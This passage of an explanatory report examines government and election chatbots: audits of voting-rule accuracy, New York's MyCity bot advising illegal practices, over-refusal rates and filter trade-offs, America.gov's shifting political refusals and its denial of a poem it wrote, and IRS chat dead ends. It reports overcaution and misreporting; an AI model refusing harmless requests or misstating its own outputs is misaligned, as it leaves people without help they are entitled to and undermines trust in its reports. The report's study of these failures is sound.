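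de la Fuente and colleagues say that the 12% could mislead voters and affect their ability to vote. The true share may be higher. Under their own marking scheme, an answer is incomplete if a voter who followed it could miss a deadline, be turned away or have a ballot rejected, so some of the 16% could do the same damage.

Answers about postal voting in Utah show how models leave things out. The state asks for four digits of identification on a postal ballot, but officials can count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When asked about this rule, the models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. When asked three broader questions about voting by mail, they mentioned the digits in only 9 of 36 answers, and explained the signature check in only 4 of those 9. A voter would therefore usually have needed to know about the rule already to learn of the exception.

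In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete, 16 percentage points fewer than in English. (One passage in the report gives the gap as 14 points, but the totals give 16.) The share of outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish. Incomplete or vague answers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the drop in accurate and complete answers, though they were no shorter than the English ones. On the simple question of whether a person can vote by mail, only 42% of Spanish answers were complete, against 77% in English. The share of accurate and complete answers fell least for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from 89% to 82%, while for Meta's Muse Spark it fell from 61% to 38%.

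These rates probably overstate the problem nationwide, because ISD chose states partly for their recent rule changes and legal disputes. They are less reliable for measuring the exact gaps between models, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. Meta's figures are the least comparable, because the researchers had to collect those answers by hand.

A bigger project found a similar error rate in October. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the project, which was done for the group Innovating for the Public Good and had collected 151,872 answers from seven services by then. The researchers copied their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they were closer to what people type. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated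 or wrong on a stated fact. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten.

Gardner also found that 32% of the answers to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

The most alarming numbers came from Forum AI, a startup co-founded by Campbell Brown, who used to run news partnerships at Meta. Its *Introducing NewsBench* tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on 3,136 prompts about news and public affairs and collected 12,542 answers. AI judges graded the answers, after Forum AI had adjusted the judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026),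 and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

The judges and the experts agreed on 86% of judgements and differed on about one in seven, so the true error rate could be well above or below 36%. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data. Across all topics, about 9% of ChatGPT's answers had an error, against 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. ChatGPT also did much better than Claude in the ISD and October tests, so the differences between services are unlikely to be due only to one marking method.

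There is less evidence from Britain. Local Government Lawyer reports that the think tank Demos tested five services on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election and found errors including a wrong election date and an invented candidate. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* puts the overall error rate at 34% of questions about three constituencies. One of the five services was Replika, a companion chatbot few people would use for this, so the average error rate may be higher than most voters would encounter.

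### Why the headline rates differ

| Test | Answers | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof News, January 2024 | 130 | Most raters called it inaccurate | 51% |
| States United, autumn 2025 | 497 | Any checkable claim wrong | 6.9% Google, 8.2% ChatGPT |
| States United, early 2026 | 402 | Any checkable claim wrong | 0% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Election answers only | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
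| Forum AI, May 2026 | Election answers only | Error, bias or poor sources | 90% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | 900 in English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | 900 in English | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | 900 in Spanish | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 45% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | A sample of voting answers | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |

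Forum AI's 90% combines factual errors with failures on bias and sources. In the table, 36 answers in 100 had a factual error, so the other 54 that failed did so only on bias or sources. An answer that cites a Chinese state newspaper for a true statement about the American system of government belongs in that group. It may deserve criticism, but it doesn't tell the reader anything false. The headline of Anchor Change's article describes the tools as "wrong 90% of the time", though the article's author, one of Forum AI's experts, defines the figure correctly in the first paragraph.

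The 36% also depends on the length of the answers. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about one answer in three contains an error. A chatbot could roughly halve its failure rate by making half as many claims. Forum AI counted small errors, such as a share price off by a few dollars, and its prompts covered much more than voting rules, which people can check on an official website.

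In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a large study of chatbots' answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was poor in 31%, but only 20% had major accuracy problems.

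Non-answers can also be mistaken for wrong answers. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots for The Washington Post with addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to name the voter's congressional district 48% of the time, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. Out of 100 guides, 48 gave no district, about 11 gave the wrong one and about 41 gave the right one. In *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, Wilkins (2026) calls the 48% an "error rate", though it is more than four times the share of guides that named a wrong district. A voter who gets no district has to look it up, but one who gets the wrong district may study candidates she cannot vote for.

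In the ISD test, the six models rejected the false claim in 91% of their 300 English answers to hostile prompts and endorsed it in only 4. Adding these answers to the 900 ordinary ones would have lowered the English error rate from 12% to about 9%, if an endorsement counts as an error. In 2024, the only question that all five models answered to every rater's satisfaction was about the claim that the 2020 election was stolen. Fact-checkers have written much more about that claim than about signature deadlines in Arizona. Five of the six models in the ISD test failed to reject a less famous claim, about the collection of other people's ballots in North Carolina.

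Developers often object that testers use the wrong product. Google said this about tests by Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, which had used a developer channel to reach some older Gemini models. Google said that the ordinary Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. ISD used developer channels for five of its six models, and its researchers accept that the public versions may have extra safeguards. The States United study used the public products and found low error rates, which gives the objection some support. But public products make serious mistakes too. In the Post's test, Amazon's Alexa+ gave the wrong district for more than one in five addresses, and Amazon then switched off the assistant's ability to make voter guides.

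The two tests that focused on voting rules in mid to late 2026 and counted only false or outdated statements were ISD's in English, which found a rate of 12%, and the October test, which found 13.9%. About one answer in eight is a reasonable estimate for somewhat difficult questions across a mix of popular chatbots. The risk is much smaller for somebody who asks ChatGPT for the date of the general election.

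### New York City's business chatbot

The chatbots in those tests belong to technology companies, but New York City also ran one of its own. Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched it in October 2023 on MyCity, the city's website for public services, to answer questions from people starting or running a business. It used Microsoft's AI services and, according to the city, drew on more than 2,000 official web pages.

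In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. The chatbot said landlords did not have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, although the city bans discrimination by source of income, with a narrow exception for some small buildings. Ten of The Markup's staff separately asked it about vouchers, and all got the same wrong answer. It also said that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and that restaurants could refuse cash, both of which are illegal. It said landlords could lock out tenants, which is illegal once a tenant has lived in the place for 30 days.

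The Associated Press found more errors a few days later. The chatbot suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. It also said that a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten, as long as the owner assessed the damage and told the customers.

Adams admitted that some of the answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, arguing that people have to use a new technology in the real world before its faults can be fixed. The city strengthened the warnings on the page and told users not to treat the answers as legal advice. This was odd for a service meant to explain the city's rules to people who had to follow them. The warning doesn't protect a shopkeeper who relies on a wrong answer, and checking every answer with a lawyer or another official page means the chatbot saves no time.

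The chatbot was still running when the administration that built it left office. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who was looking for savings to close a budget gap, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. Nearly two years after the first reports, his office confirmed that the city would shut it down.

The MyCity case study gives no error rate, because the reporters were looking for failures. The city said at the time that the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers, which could also be true. But a chatbot that is right about opening hours and wrong about who may rent a flat could answer most questions correctly and still be unfit for its job.

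### Whether human staff do better

Government office staff also give wrong answers. A chatbot that is wrong one time in eight might still be an improvement if staff are wrong one time in five.

There is some evidence that officials give wrong answers. The US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the country's tax agency, sent people on unannounced visits to centres that help taxpayers in person. Staff answered one of the test questions wrongly on 20 visits. So many wrong answers to the same question suggest a shared gap in training or guidance more than unrelated mistakes.

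This is enough to rule out perfection as the standard for chatbots, but it does not show whether chatbots or human staff are more reliable. The visits were about tax and the audits were about voting, and an error count from one cannot be compared with a percentage from the other. A fair comparison would put the same questions to election staff and chatbots and mark both by the same rules, which none of the election audits did. Under ISD's strict marking, which fails an answer for leaving out an exception, human staff might well score badly too.

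Chatbots and human staff also differ in ways other than accuracy. A member of staff can ask which county a voter lives in, notice that she is confused, or fetch a colleague. A chatbot is available at midnight and saves the user a trip. But its mistakes can reach more people than an official's, because it can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, as the ten identical answers about housing vouchers suggest. A company can also correct a chatbot everywhere at once, and both Amazon and OpenAI appear to have changed theirs soon after the Post contacted them. However, a deployer may be able to act quickly and still not do so, as New York's experience shows.

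Without a chatbot, many people would have used a search engine, asked a friend or guessed, rather than asked an official. A fairly accurate chatbot could help them, especially if it links to the official page. But it adds a risk of error for people who would otherwise have gone straight to that page.

### From a wrong answer to a harmed person

A chatbot's wrong answer in an audit harms nobody, because the person asking already knows the right one. A voter loses her vote to a chatbot's error only if she asks the chatbot, gets an answer that is wrong on a point that matters to her, believes it, finds no correction in time and acts on it. The audits measure fairly well how often chatbots give such wrong answers, but they provide little evidence about the other steps.

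In the October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting were wrong or outdated. Gardner puts the share that could mislead a voter at 5.9%, counting mistakes that could make someone miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

The number of people who ask chatbots about elections is uncertain. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults in October, 8% said they were using chatbots for this purpose, and most of those wanted to know about candidates or issues (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Schaul and Duncan cite another survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. The two surveys may well have covered different periods and tools, and people who read an AI summary above their search results may not think of it as using a chatbot.

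If each of Pew's 8% had asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers had been seriously misleading, roughly one adult in 200, or more than a million people, would have received such an answer. Far fewer would have acted on it, since some would have known better, some would have checked and some were not going to vote anyway. Nobody has measured how many people acted on such answers.

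Many people would probably believe what they read. In a poll described by Anchor Change, 59% of voters who already used AI for political information said they trusted the answers. Bad answers can also be hard to recognize. In the 2024 test, the inaccurate answers were longer on average than the accurate ones, and Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. Most of the voter guides that the Post collected carried a warning or pointed to an official tool, but often below hundreds of words of confident detail.

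None of these audits followed real voters or identified anyone who lost a vote because of a chatbot. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because a rejected ballot does not record where the voter got their information, and someone who missed a deadline may never learn that the date they were given was wrong. Losses are easier to prove when there is a receipt, as there was for the Air Canada passenger.

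The MyCity reporting has the same limit. It showed what the chatbot told people, but not that a landlord turned someone away as a result. If one did, the person harmed was a tenant with a housing voucher, who had never used the chatbot and would have no reason to suspect it was involved.

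## How refusals and topic limits withhold information

Answering fewer questions reduces the number of wrong answers a chatbot gives, but also the number of right ones. A chatbot can abstain when its confidence is low, and it can also refuse questions it could answer correctly. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.

### Where an answer can stop

The developer's **training** can stop a chatbot from answering. Raters give low scores to answers that would help someone build a weapon, for example, and higher scores to replies that decline. The model learns a general tendency to decline from many such cases and has no list of banned questions. It then writes the refusal itself. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of types of refusal, collected 144 refusals from GPT-4o that gave no reason, and 72% of them had identical wording: "I'm sorry,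 I can't assist with that request." Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons.

A **filter** is a separate program that checks the user's message before the model answers, or the answer before the user sees it. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, filters flag requests to that model about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and building advanced AI, among other things. The model doesn't answer a flagged question, even one it might have answered well.

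The third place is the deployer's **system prompt or topic list**. The benefits office's instruction not to discuss individual appeals is one example. Deployers often have good reasons for such limits. A bank doesn't want to give legal advice by accident, and a chatbot with a narrow job is easier to check. A topic rule can also send people somewhere useful. In August 2024, five US secretaries of state complained that Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X, had given false ballot deadlines, and they wanted it to send voters to an official website. Fortune (2024) reported that X then put a line above Grok's election answers pointing to Vote.gov, so users still got an answer along with a reliable source.

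Anyone who wants to reduce over-refusal has to know where the refusals come from. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 harmless, controversial and harmful test prompts to six models in August 2026. Technical data returned with the replies showed where each refusal had happened. Anthropic's Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals itself. A filter stopped another 794 prompts, including 517 that the test makers had labelled harmless. Retraining Opus 5 to refuse less would not have unblocked any of those 517. Filters played a much smaller part for the other models, and stopped fewer than 40 prompts for each of Google's two.

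### Why harmless questions look harmful

Models and filters learn from examples, and they learn to recognise the wording of a request more easily than its purpose, which the text often doesn't state. Some invented cases show the difficulty. A father whose toddler has swallowed some tablets asks how many are dangerous, and a poisoner might ask the same. A 15-year-old gives her age and asks how emergency contraception works, so her message combines a child's age with a sexual topic. A woman who suspects her husband of following her asks how someone could track a phone without its owner noticing, which a stalker would also want to know. An office worker who fears that her boss has made her part of a fraud asks how people hide payments from an auditor, because she wants to know where she stands legally.

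All four have a better reason than most people to want a quick answer. They could explain why they are asking, but a poisoner can also claim to be a worried father, so the model has to treat the explanation with some caution. The main published results do not report medicines, sexual health, abuse or law separately, so it is unclear how often current chatbots refuse questions like these.

Wording alone seems to trigger some refusals. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 models that their developers had released for anyone to run. One of these, Meta's old Llama-3-8B, refused to help with a website for "debatable content" about freedom of speech. When a test message expressed pride in being Jewish and asked for nothing discriminatory, the same model replied that it could not say anything discriminatory.

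### When harmful requests are rare

If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a very accurate filter stops will be harmless. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore stops 990 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so about 91% of the requests it refuses are harmless.

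In general, if h is the harmful share of requests, c the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly stops, then

share of refusals that hit harmless requests = (1 − h)f ÷ [(1 − h)f + hc]

Changing one number at a time shows what matters most.

| Per 1,000,000 requests | Harmful stopped | Harmless stopped | Harmless share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
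| The example above | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Filter catches every harmful request | 1,000 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Filter wrongly stops only 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| Ten times as many harmful requests | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| Half of all requests are harmful | 495,000 | 5,000 | 1% |

The last row resembles a laboratory test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. A developer who looked only at such a test would see one mistaken refusal in a hundred and could be surprised by the complaints after launch.

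The filter may be worth having even though 91% of the requests it blocks are harmless. It blocks about ten harmless requests for every harmful one, so it does more good than harm if a harmful answer does, on average, more than ten times as much damage as a needless refusal. That is easily true of instructions for a biological weapon, but much less likely for the dangerous dose of a common painkiller, because a poisoner can find it elsewhere and a frightened parent needs it at once.

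Developers publish little about how often their filters are wrong. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had tuned the filters conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The filters trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests they were right to stop, and one session can contain many requests, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. Anthropic reported fewer false alarms for the later Fable 5.1 than Fable 5 had at launch, but said the filters would still block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution".

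### How often models over-refuse

Researchers measure over-refusal by sending a model harmless prompts that look risky and counting how many it refuses. XSTest, an early test of this kind, pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. OR-Bench is a larger collection of borderline prompts that resemble unsafe instructions. A model could get a perfect score on the harmless prompts by answering everything, so a fair test must also count how often it gives harmful answers.

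Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often 21 models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones, and found almost no correlation between the two rates (−0.03). On OR-Bench, the small Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. A small DeepSeek model refused only 0.26% of the harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of the harmful ones. Both rates were below 1% for Qwen-2.5-7B, from China's Alibaba. These models are old, but the results show that a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety and that a developer can sometimes keep both kinds of error low.

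The table shows the share of harmless prompts that newer models refused in Jordan's August 2026 tests. FalseReject is a more recent test with harder prompts. Two AI judges had to agree before a reply counted as a refusal.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard part | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Opus 5 with its filter | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
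| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

XSTest is now too easy to distinguish good models from one another. OR-Bench and FalseReject still distinguish them, but they use prompts that tend to provoke refusals, so a rate of 27% on FalseReject doesn't mean that a chatbot refuses a quarter of ordinary questions. Testing a model without its filter can also be misleading. The two rows for Opus 5 show that the filter made nearly three-quarters of the mistaken refusals on the hard part of OR-Bench. Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" for Fable 5 itself in areas such as user wellbeing and bias, but that doesn't rule out a filter that stops harmless questions about biology.

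Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. A simple program that looks for apologetic openings put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8% of all Jordan's prompts, while the judges put it at 20.9%. The program's figure is higher because GPT-5 mini often begins with a refusal and then answers anyway. The same program missed over a third of Opus 5's refusals, which are more conversational.

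Over-refusal may be worse for spoken requests than for written ones. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take audio as input and found an average over-refusal rate of 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni. The models and prompts differ from those in the text tests, so the comparison is rough. The rates fell when the researchers added a written description of the background to the recording. They also changed with the system prompt, so a deployer can raise or lower over-refusal without changing the model.

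### What refusals prevent

Chatbots have a strong reason to refuse when an answer could help someone kill. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini had all produced information that could help with a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). These chatbots therefore answer some harmful questions they should refuse, while also refusing too many harmless ones.

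Filters that block harmless prompts can also provide much of the protection against harmful ones. On HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts that Jordan included, Opus 5 wrote a refusal to only 59.7%. Its filter stopped another 34.6%, for a total of about 94%. Switching the filter off to allow the 517 harmless prompts would also have let through a lot of harmful material.

A needless refusal harms the person who asked, while a dangerous answer can lead to an attack on people who may never have used a chatbot. The person refused usually loses little, perhaps a few minutes with a search engine, but the father with the toddler may not have those minutes. Needless refusals are also harder for a company to notice, because most people who get one just close the window, whereas a dangerous answer can end up in the newspapers. This probably makes companies more cautious, although customers who can easily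 switch to a rival push them the other way.

### Answering in part

A model can answer a question fully, partly or not at all. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rates the severity of refusals on a five-step scale. At step 1 the model answers. At step 2 it leaves out some details or offers a safe alternative. At step 3 it refuses with little explanation, and at step 4 it refuses and dwells on policy. At step 5 it also refuses related safe questions, scolds the user or ends the conversation. A test that records only whether the model refused scores steps 3 and 5 the same, though a user can still ask something else after a step 3 refusal.

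Developers can train a model to base its response on whether the answer would be safe, rather than on a guess about the user's intent. If someone asks what happens when bleach mixes with other cleaning products, the model can list the products to keep apart, describe the symptoms of breathing the gas, and advise getting into fresh air and calling for help. It can leave out the quantities that would produce the most gas. That answer would help a cleaner who feels dizzy but be of little use to someone planning to poison people.

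Leaving out only the dangerous details has risks. A patient user can ask several harmless-looking questions and assemble the dangerous answer from the replies. The model also has to decide which details are dangerous, and it may remove one that a legitimate user needs. If the father gets only general advice about keeping medicines out of reach, his question hasn't been answered. After a flat refusal, users at least know to look elsewhere, but they may mistake a partial answer for a complete one, as with a benefits answer that omits an exception. The model can avoid this by saying what kind of detail it has left out.

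OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at responding safely to unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals, which suggests that developers can improve both at once.

When a filter flags a request to Fable 5 on certain topics, Anthropic has an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it instead. A student whose harmless biology question is flagged therefore still gets help, though possibly not the best available.

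### The America.gov chatbot

All of these refusals are at least meant for safety. Topic limits can have other purposes, and it is hard for the public to tell what the purpose is, as the US government's chatbot shows.

America.gov uses more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, forms, fees and deadlines, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). On its first day, 29 September 2026, it also answered questions about politics. Weissert's Associated Press story, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026), quotes replies that contradicted President Trump. The chatbot said that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election, that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that recent global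 warming comes largely from human emissions.

The chatbot's replies began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. When asked again about the 2020 election, it replied that it could not answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies, both of which are matters of public record.

The next day, the chatbot's responses were inconsistent. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reports that it refused to tell her who had won when she asked at about 9:15 a.m. An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but the chatbot told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. In Florida, responses varied with the wording of the question. By the time Lotz's article came out that afternoon, the chatbot was answering her again. The Straits Times reported that it had meanwhile continued to reject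 Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, and cited official price data.

Reporters have documented how the replies changed, but not why. According to the headline on the Associated Press story in Fortune, the White House made the chatbot stop answering, but The Straits Times found it unclear whether the administration had changed any settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information. Lotz asked the General Services Administration, a federal agency, about the chatbot's restrictions, but it did not immediately reply.

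The timing is the best evidence that someone deliberately changed the chatbot. Within hours of the first news reports, it began refusing to discuss several embarrassing subjects, and its refusals were worded as if they followed a rule about politics. Somebody may have added such a rule to the system prompt, either to protect the president or to keep a passport and pension service out of political arguments.

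There are also innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, told Lotz that these questions might be so close to the model's limit on political topics that chance decides each reply. According to Lotz, the service also runs on both Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, which might respond differently to the same question. Jordan's tests give Nesting's explanation some support. Jordan took harmless prompts that a model had refused and put them to the same model four more times. Depending on the model, between 2% and 15% of them got a mixture of answers and refusals. (The share is considerably higher if borderline replies are counted more loosely.) America.gov also stores some answers for up to two hours and reuses them, which could give neighbours different replies but wouldn't explain the first refusal.

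Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, thought chance might be responsible, but that the restrictions could also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party. Both could be true. A vaguely worded rule against political commentary would make it unclear whether many factual questions were allowed, and chance would decide which ones the chatbot answered.

Asking the chatbot does not settle the matter, as it told Axios, the outlet Lotz writes for, that it could not share its internal instructions. Chatbots' accounts of their own behaviour are also unreliable. *The US government's new AI chatbot* (Dent, 2026) describes how America.gov wrote a bureaucratic version of a poem from the video game Minecraft and then denied having done so. The poem had nothing to do with government services, so the chatbot's topic limits did not reliably block unrelated requests.

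In one refusal, the chatbot told Lotz that it answers only questions about government services and "official information". The National Archives publishes the electoral votes, but someone who did not already know the result could reasonably conclude from this reply that the government has no official record of who won. The chatbot could have given the same reply because the search found no document, the model had low confidence in its answer, a filter had misclassified the question or an official had put the subject off limits. The user needs to know the reason, because rephrasing the question could help if a filter misclassified it but is pointless if the deployer has banned the subject.

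A deployer can fix much of this with one sentence and a link, such as "This service does not discuss elections, but the National Archives publishes the results." Explaining a safety filter is harder because the explanation may help people get around it, but a company can still tell users that a limit exists. Anthropic at first did not tell users when it restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's later announcement that users would see every time an older model took over such a request, and that software connecting directly to the model would receive a reason for each refusal.

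America.gov's ordinary work matters more than its answers about 2020. At launch it could only provide information. The government plans a new version for early 2027 that will let people complete applications and renewals, including enrolment in Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. If that version replies that it cannot help with a question about eligibility, an applicant may conclude that she does not qualify.

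## How a chatbot can keep people from reaching a service

A chatbot that answers every question correctly can still fail to provide the service people need, because many of them need something done. For example, a taxpayer who cannot pay a bill needs a payment plan, and a claimant whose benefit has stopped needs the office to accept her appeal. Each has to find the chatbot, make it understand the problem, prove their identity and complete the task, and must be able to reach a human if any of these steps fails.

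Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study public administration, call the difficulties people face in dealing with government "administrative burden". Their 2018 book of that name divides it into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what help exists, who qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, fees and waiting. Psychological costs are the resulting stress, stigma and loss of control. In the dead-end version of her story, the claimant faced all three. She searched for a date that should have been easy to find, and would have had to travel to the office to ask for it, while her income was stopped.

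Herd and Moynihan argue that administrative burdens are hardest on people with the least time, money and health to spare, and that governments sometimes create them on purpose to reduce the number of claimants. A chatbot can add to these burdens even if no one intends it to. If an office replaces a five-minute phone call with a chatbot, and a claimant then has to search for forty minutes to find her answer, the office saves money but its accounts don't show the time she lost.

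### What goes wrong at each step

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has a chatbot for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), covers the chatbot and the live chat with staff that follows it. It is unusually detailed about where people get stuck. The chatbot gives prewritten responses on set topics, and IRS officials told the auditors that it uses no generative AI, so the audit is poor evidence of how well language models understand people. A newer chatbot could still leave people stuck at the later steps, which depend mostly on identity checks and staffing.

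**Finding the right chatbot** can be hard because the IRS has different ones for different subjects. Its collection chatbot appears on four IRS web pages, including the one for making a payment. The Taxpayer Advocacy Panel, a group of citizens who advise the IRS, complained that the service was fragmented. A taxpayer may well use the wrong chatbot and conclude that the IRS cannot help.

The chatbot handled menu choices much better than typed keywords. In March 2025 the auditors followed 206 routes through the menus and found fault with 29 of them (14%). Some responses contained broken links, and one offered a form without explaining how to fill it in. The other 86% passed, which is the most favourable result in the audit. The auditors also typed in 53 keywords, and for 44 of them (83%) the chatbot either failed to recognise the term or gave an insufficient response. "Debit Card" brought back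 the opening menu, and some other terms produced computer code. Nobody knows how often taxpayers type these terms, so the failure rate for real searches may differ from 83%.

The Spanish version had no search box, so its users could only pick from the menus. This mattered little while the English search was so bad. The IRS has since told TIGTA that it has repaired the links and the English keywords, but for Spanish it has only asked its supplier for a search box. The repairs will leave a wider gap between the two versions until the Spanish search box arrives.

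A language model would almost certainly recognise "debit card", and would let Spanish speakers type too. But it could also give false answers, which a script largely avoids if someone keeps it up to date.

Taxpayers must **prove their identity** before IRS staff can discuss their tax details in a live chat, because the law forbids the IRS to disclose those details to the wrong person. At first, they could do this only if they had chosen the right options earlier, in the chatbot. Otherwise, staff could give them only general information. In March 2025 the IRS began testing a link that staff could send during the chat to let taxpayers prove their identity, but a taxpayer without an online account may need 15 to 20 minutes to create one while the staff member waits. The chatbot now warns people in advance that they need an online account, which saves time but does not help those who cannot create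 one.

The checks hinder taxpayers but also protect them. TIGTA reviewed the chats of 40 staff and found that 24 had been handling several at once, which increases the risk of sending one person's details to another. But someone who fails an online check needs another way to prove their identity, and the phone is a poor one. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the IRS line for people who must prove their identity to get their refund received 2.4 million calls in the 2026 filing season, and staff answered 19% of them.

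**Completing a task** is different from having a conversation about it. In *Using voice and chat bots to improve the collection taxpayer experience*, Guillot (2022), then a senior IRS official, reported that voice bots able to check identity had handled more than a million calls in about three and a half months and had created, changed or extended about 7,600 payment plans. That is fewer than one plan per hundred calls. Many callers presumably wanted something else, such as an account transcript, so this isn't the bots' success rate. But the number of calls handled is weak evidence of how many people got what they needed.

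Reaching a human was the weakest step. Taxpayers get to the IRS's live chat through its chatbot. The IRS recorded about 636,000 live chats in 2023 and 2024, of which 46% ended with the problem marked as resolved. In about 137,000 cases, the taxpayer left before a member of staff joined. Another 127,000 chats ended when one side left or the connection failed, though some of those taxpayers may already have had their answer. In 81,000 cases, staff told the taxpayer to phone instead.

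A taxpayer could try the chatbot, wait for live chat, follow the advice to phone the collection line, and still not reach anyone. In the 2026 filing season, staff answered 55% of calls to that line, after an average of 19 minutes on hold. The number of people who gave up before reaching live chat staff rose from about 34,000 in 2023 (excluding January) to 103,000 in 2024. The IRS then lost a fifth of its live chat staff in the job cuts of 2025.

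### Why the containment rate misleads

Organizations often judge their chatbots by containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a human. The measure is popular because it is easy to calculate and tracks savings on staff, but it does not distinguish people who got what they needed from people who gave up.

Suppose 10,000 people contact a chatbot and 7,000 of the conversations end there. The containment rate is 70%, even if the chatbot solved the problem for only 4,500 people and the other 2,500 left with nothing. The rate can even rise when the service is made worse. In the table, the chatbot always solves the same 4,500 problems, and staff solve 90% of those that reach them. Only the ease of reaching staff changes.

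| Per 10,000 contacts | As above | Staff harder to reach | Staff easier to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| End in the chatbot | 7,000 | 8,500 | 5,500 |
| Solved by the chatbot | 4,500 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Solved by staff | 2,700 | 1,350 | 4,050 |
| Gave up in the chatbot | 2,500 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| **Containment rate** | 70% | 85% | 55% |
| **Problems solved** | 72% | 58.5% | 85.5% |

A manager with a containment target would choose the middle design, which solves the fewest problems. This can happen without anyone wishing the public harm. Someone only has to move the "talk to a person" button to a less prominent place and see the next monthly report improve.

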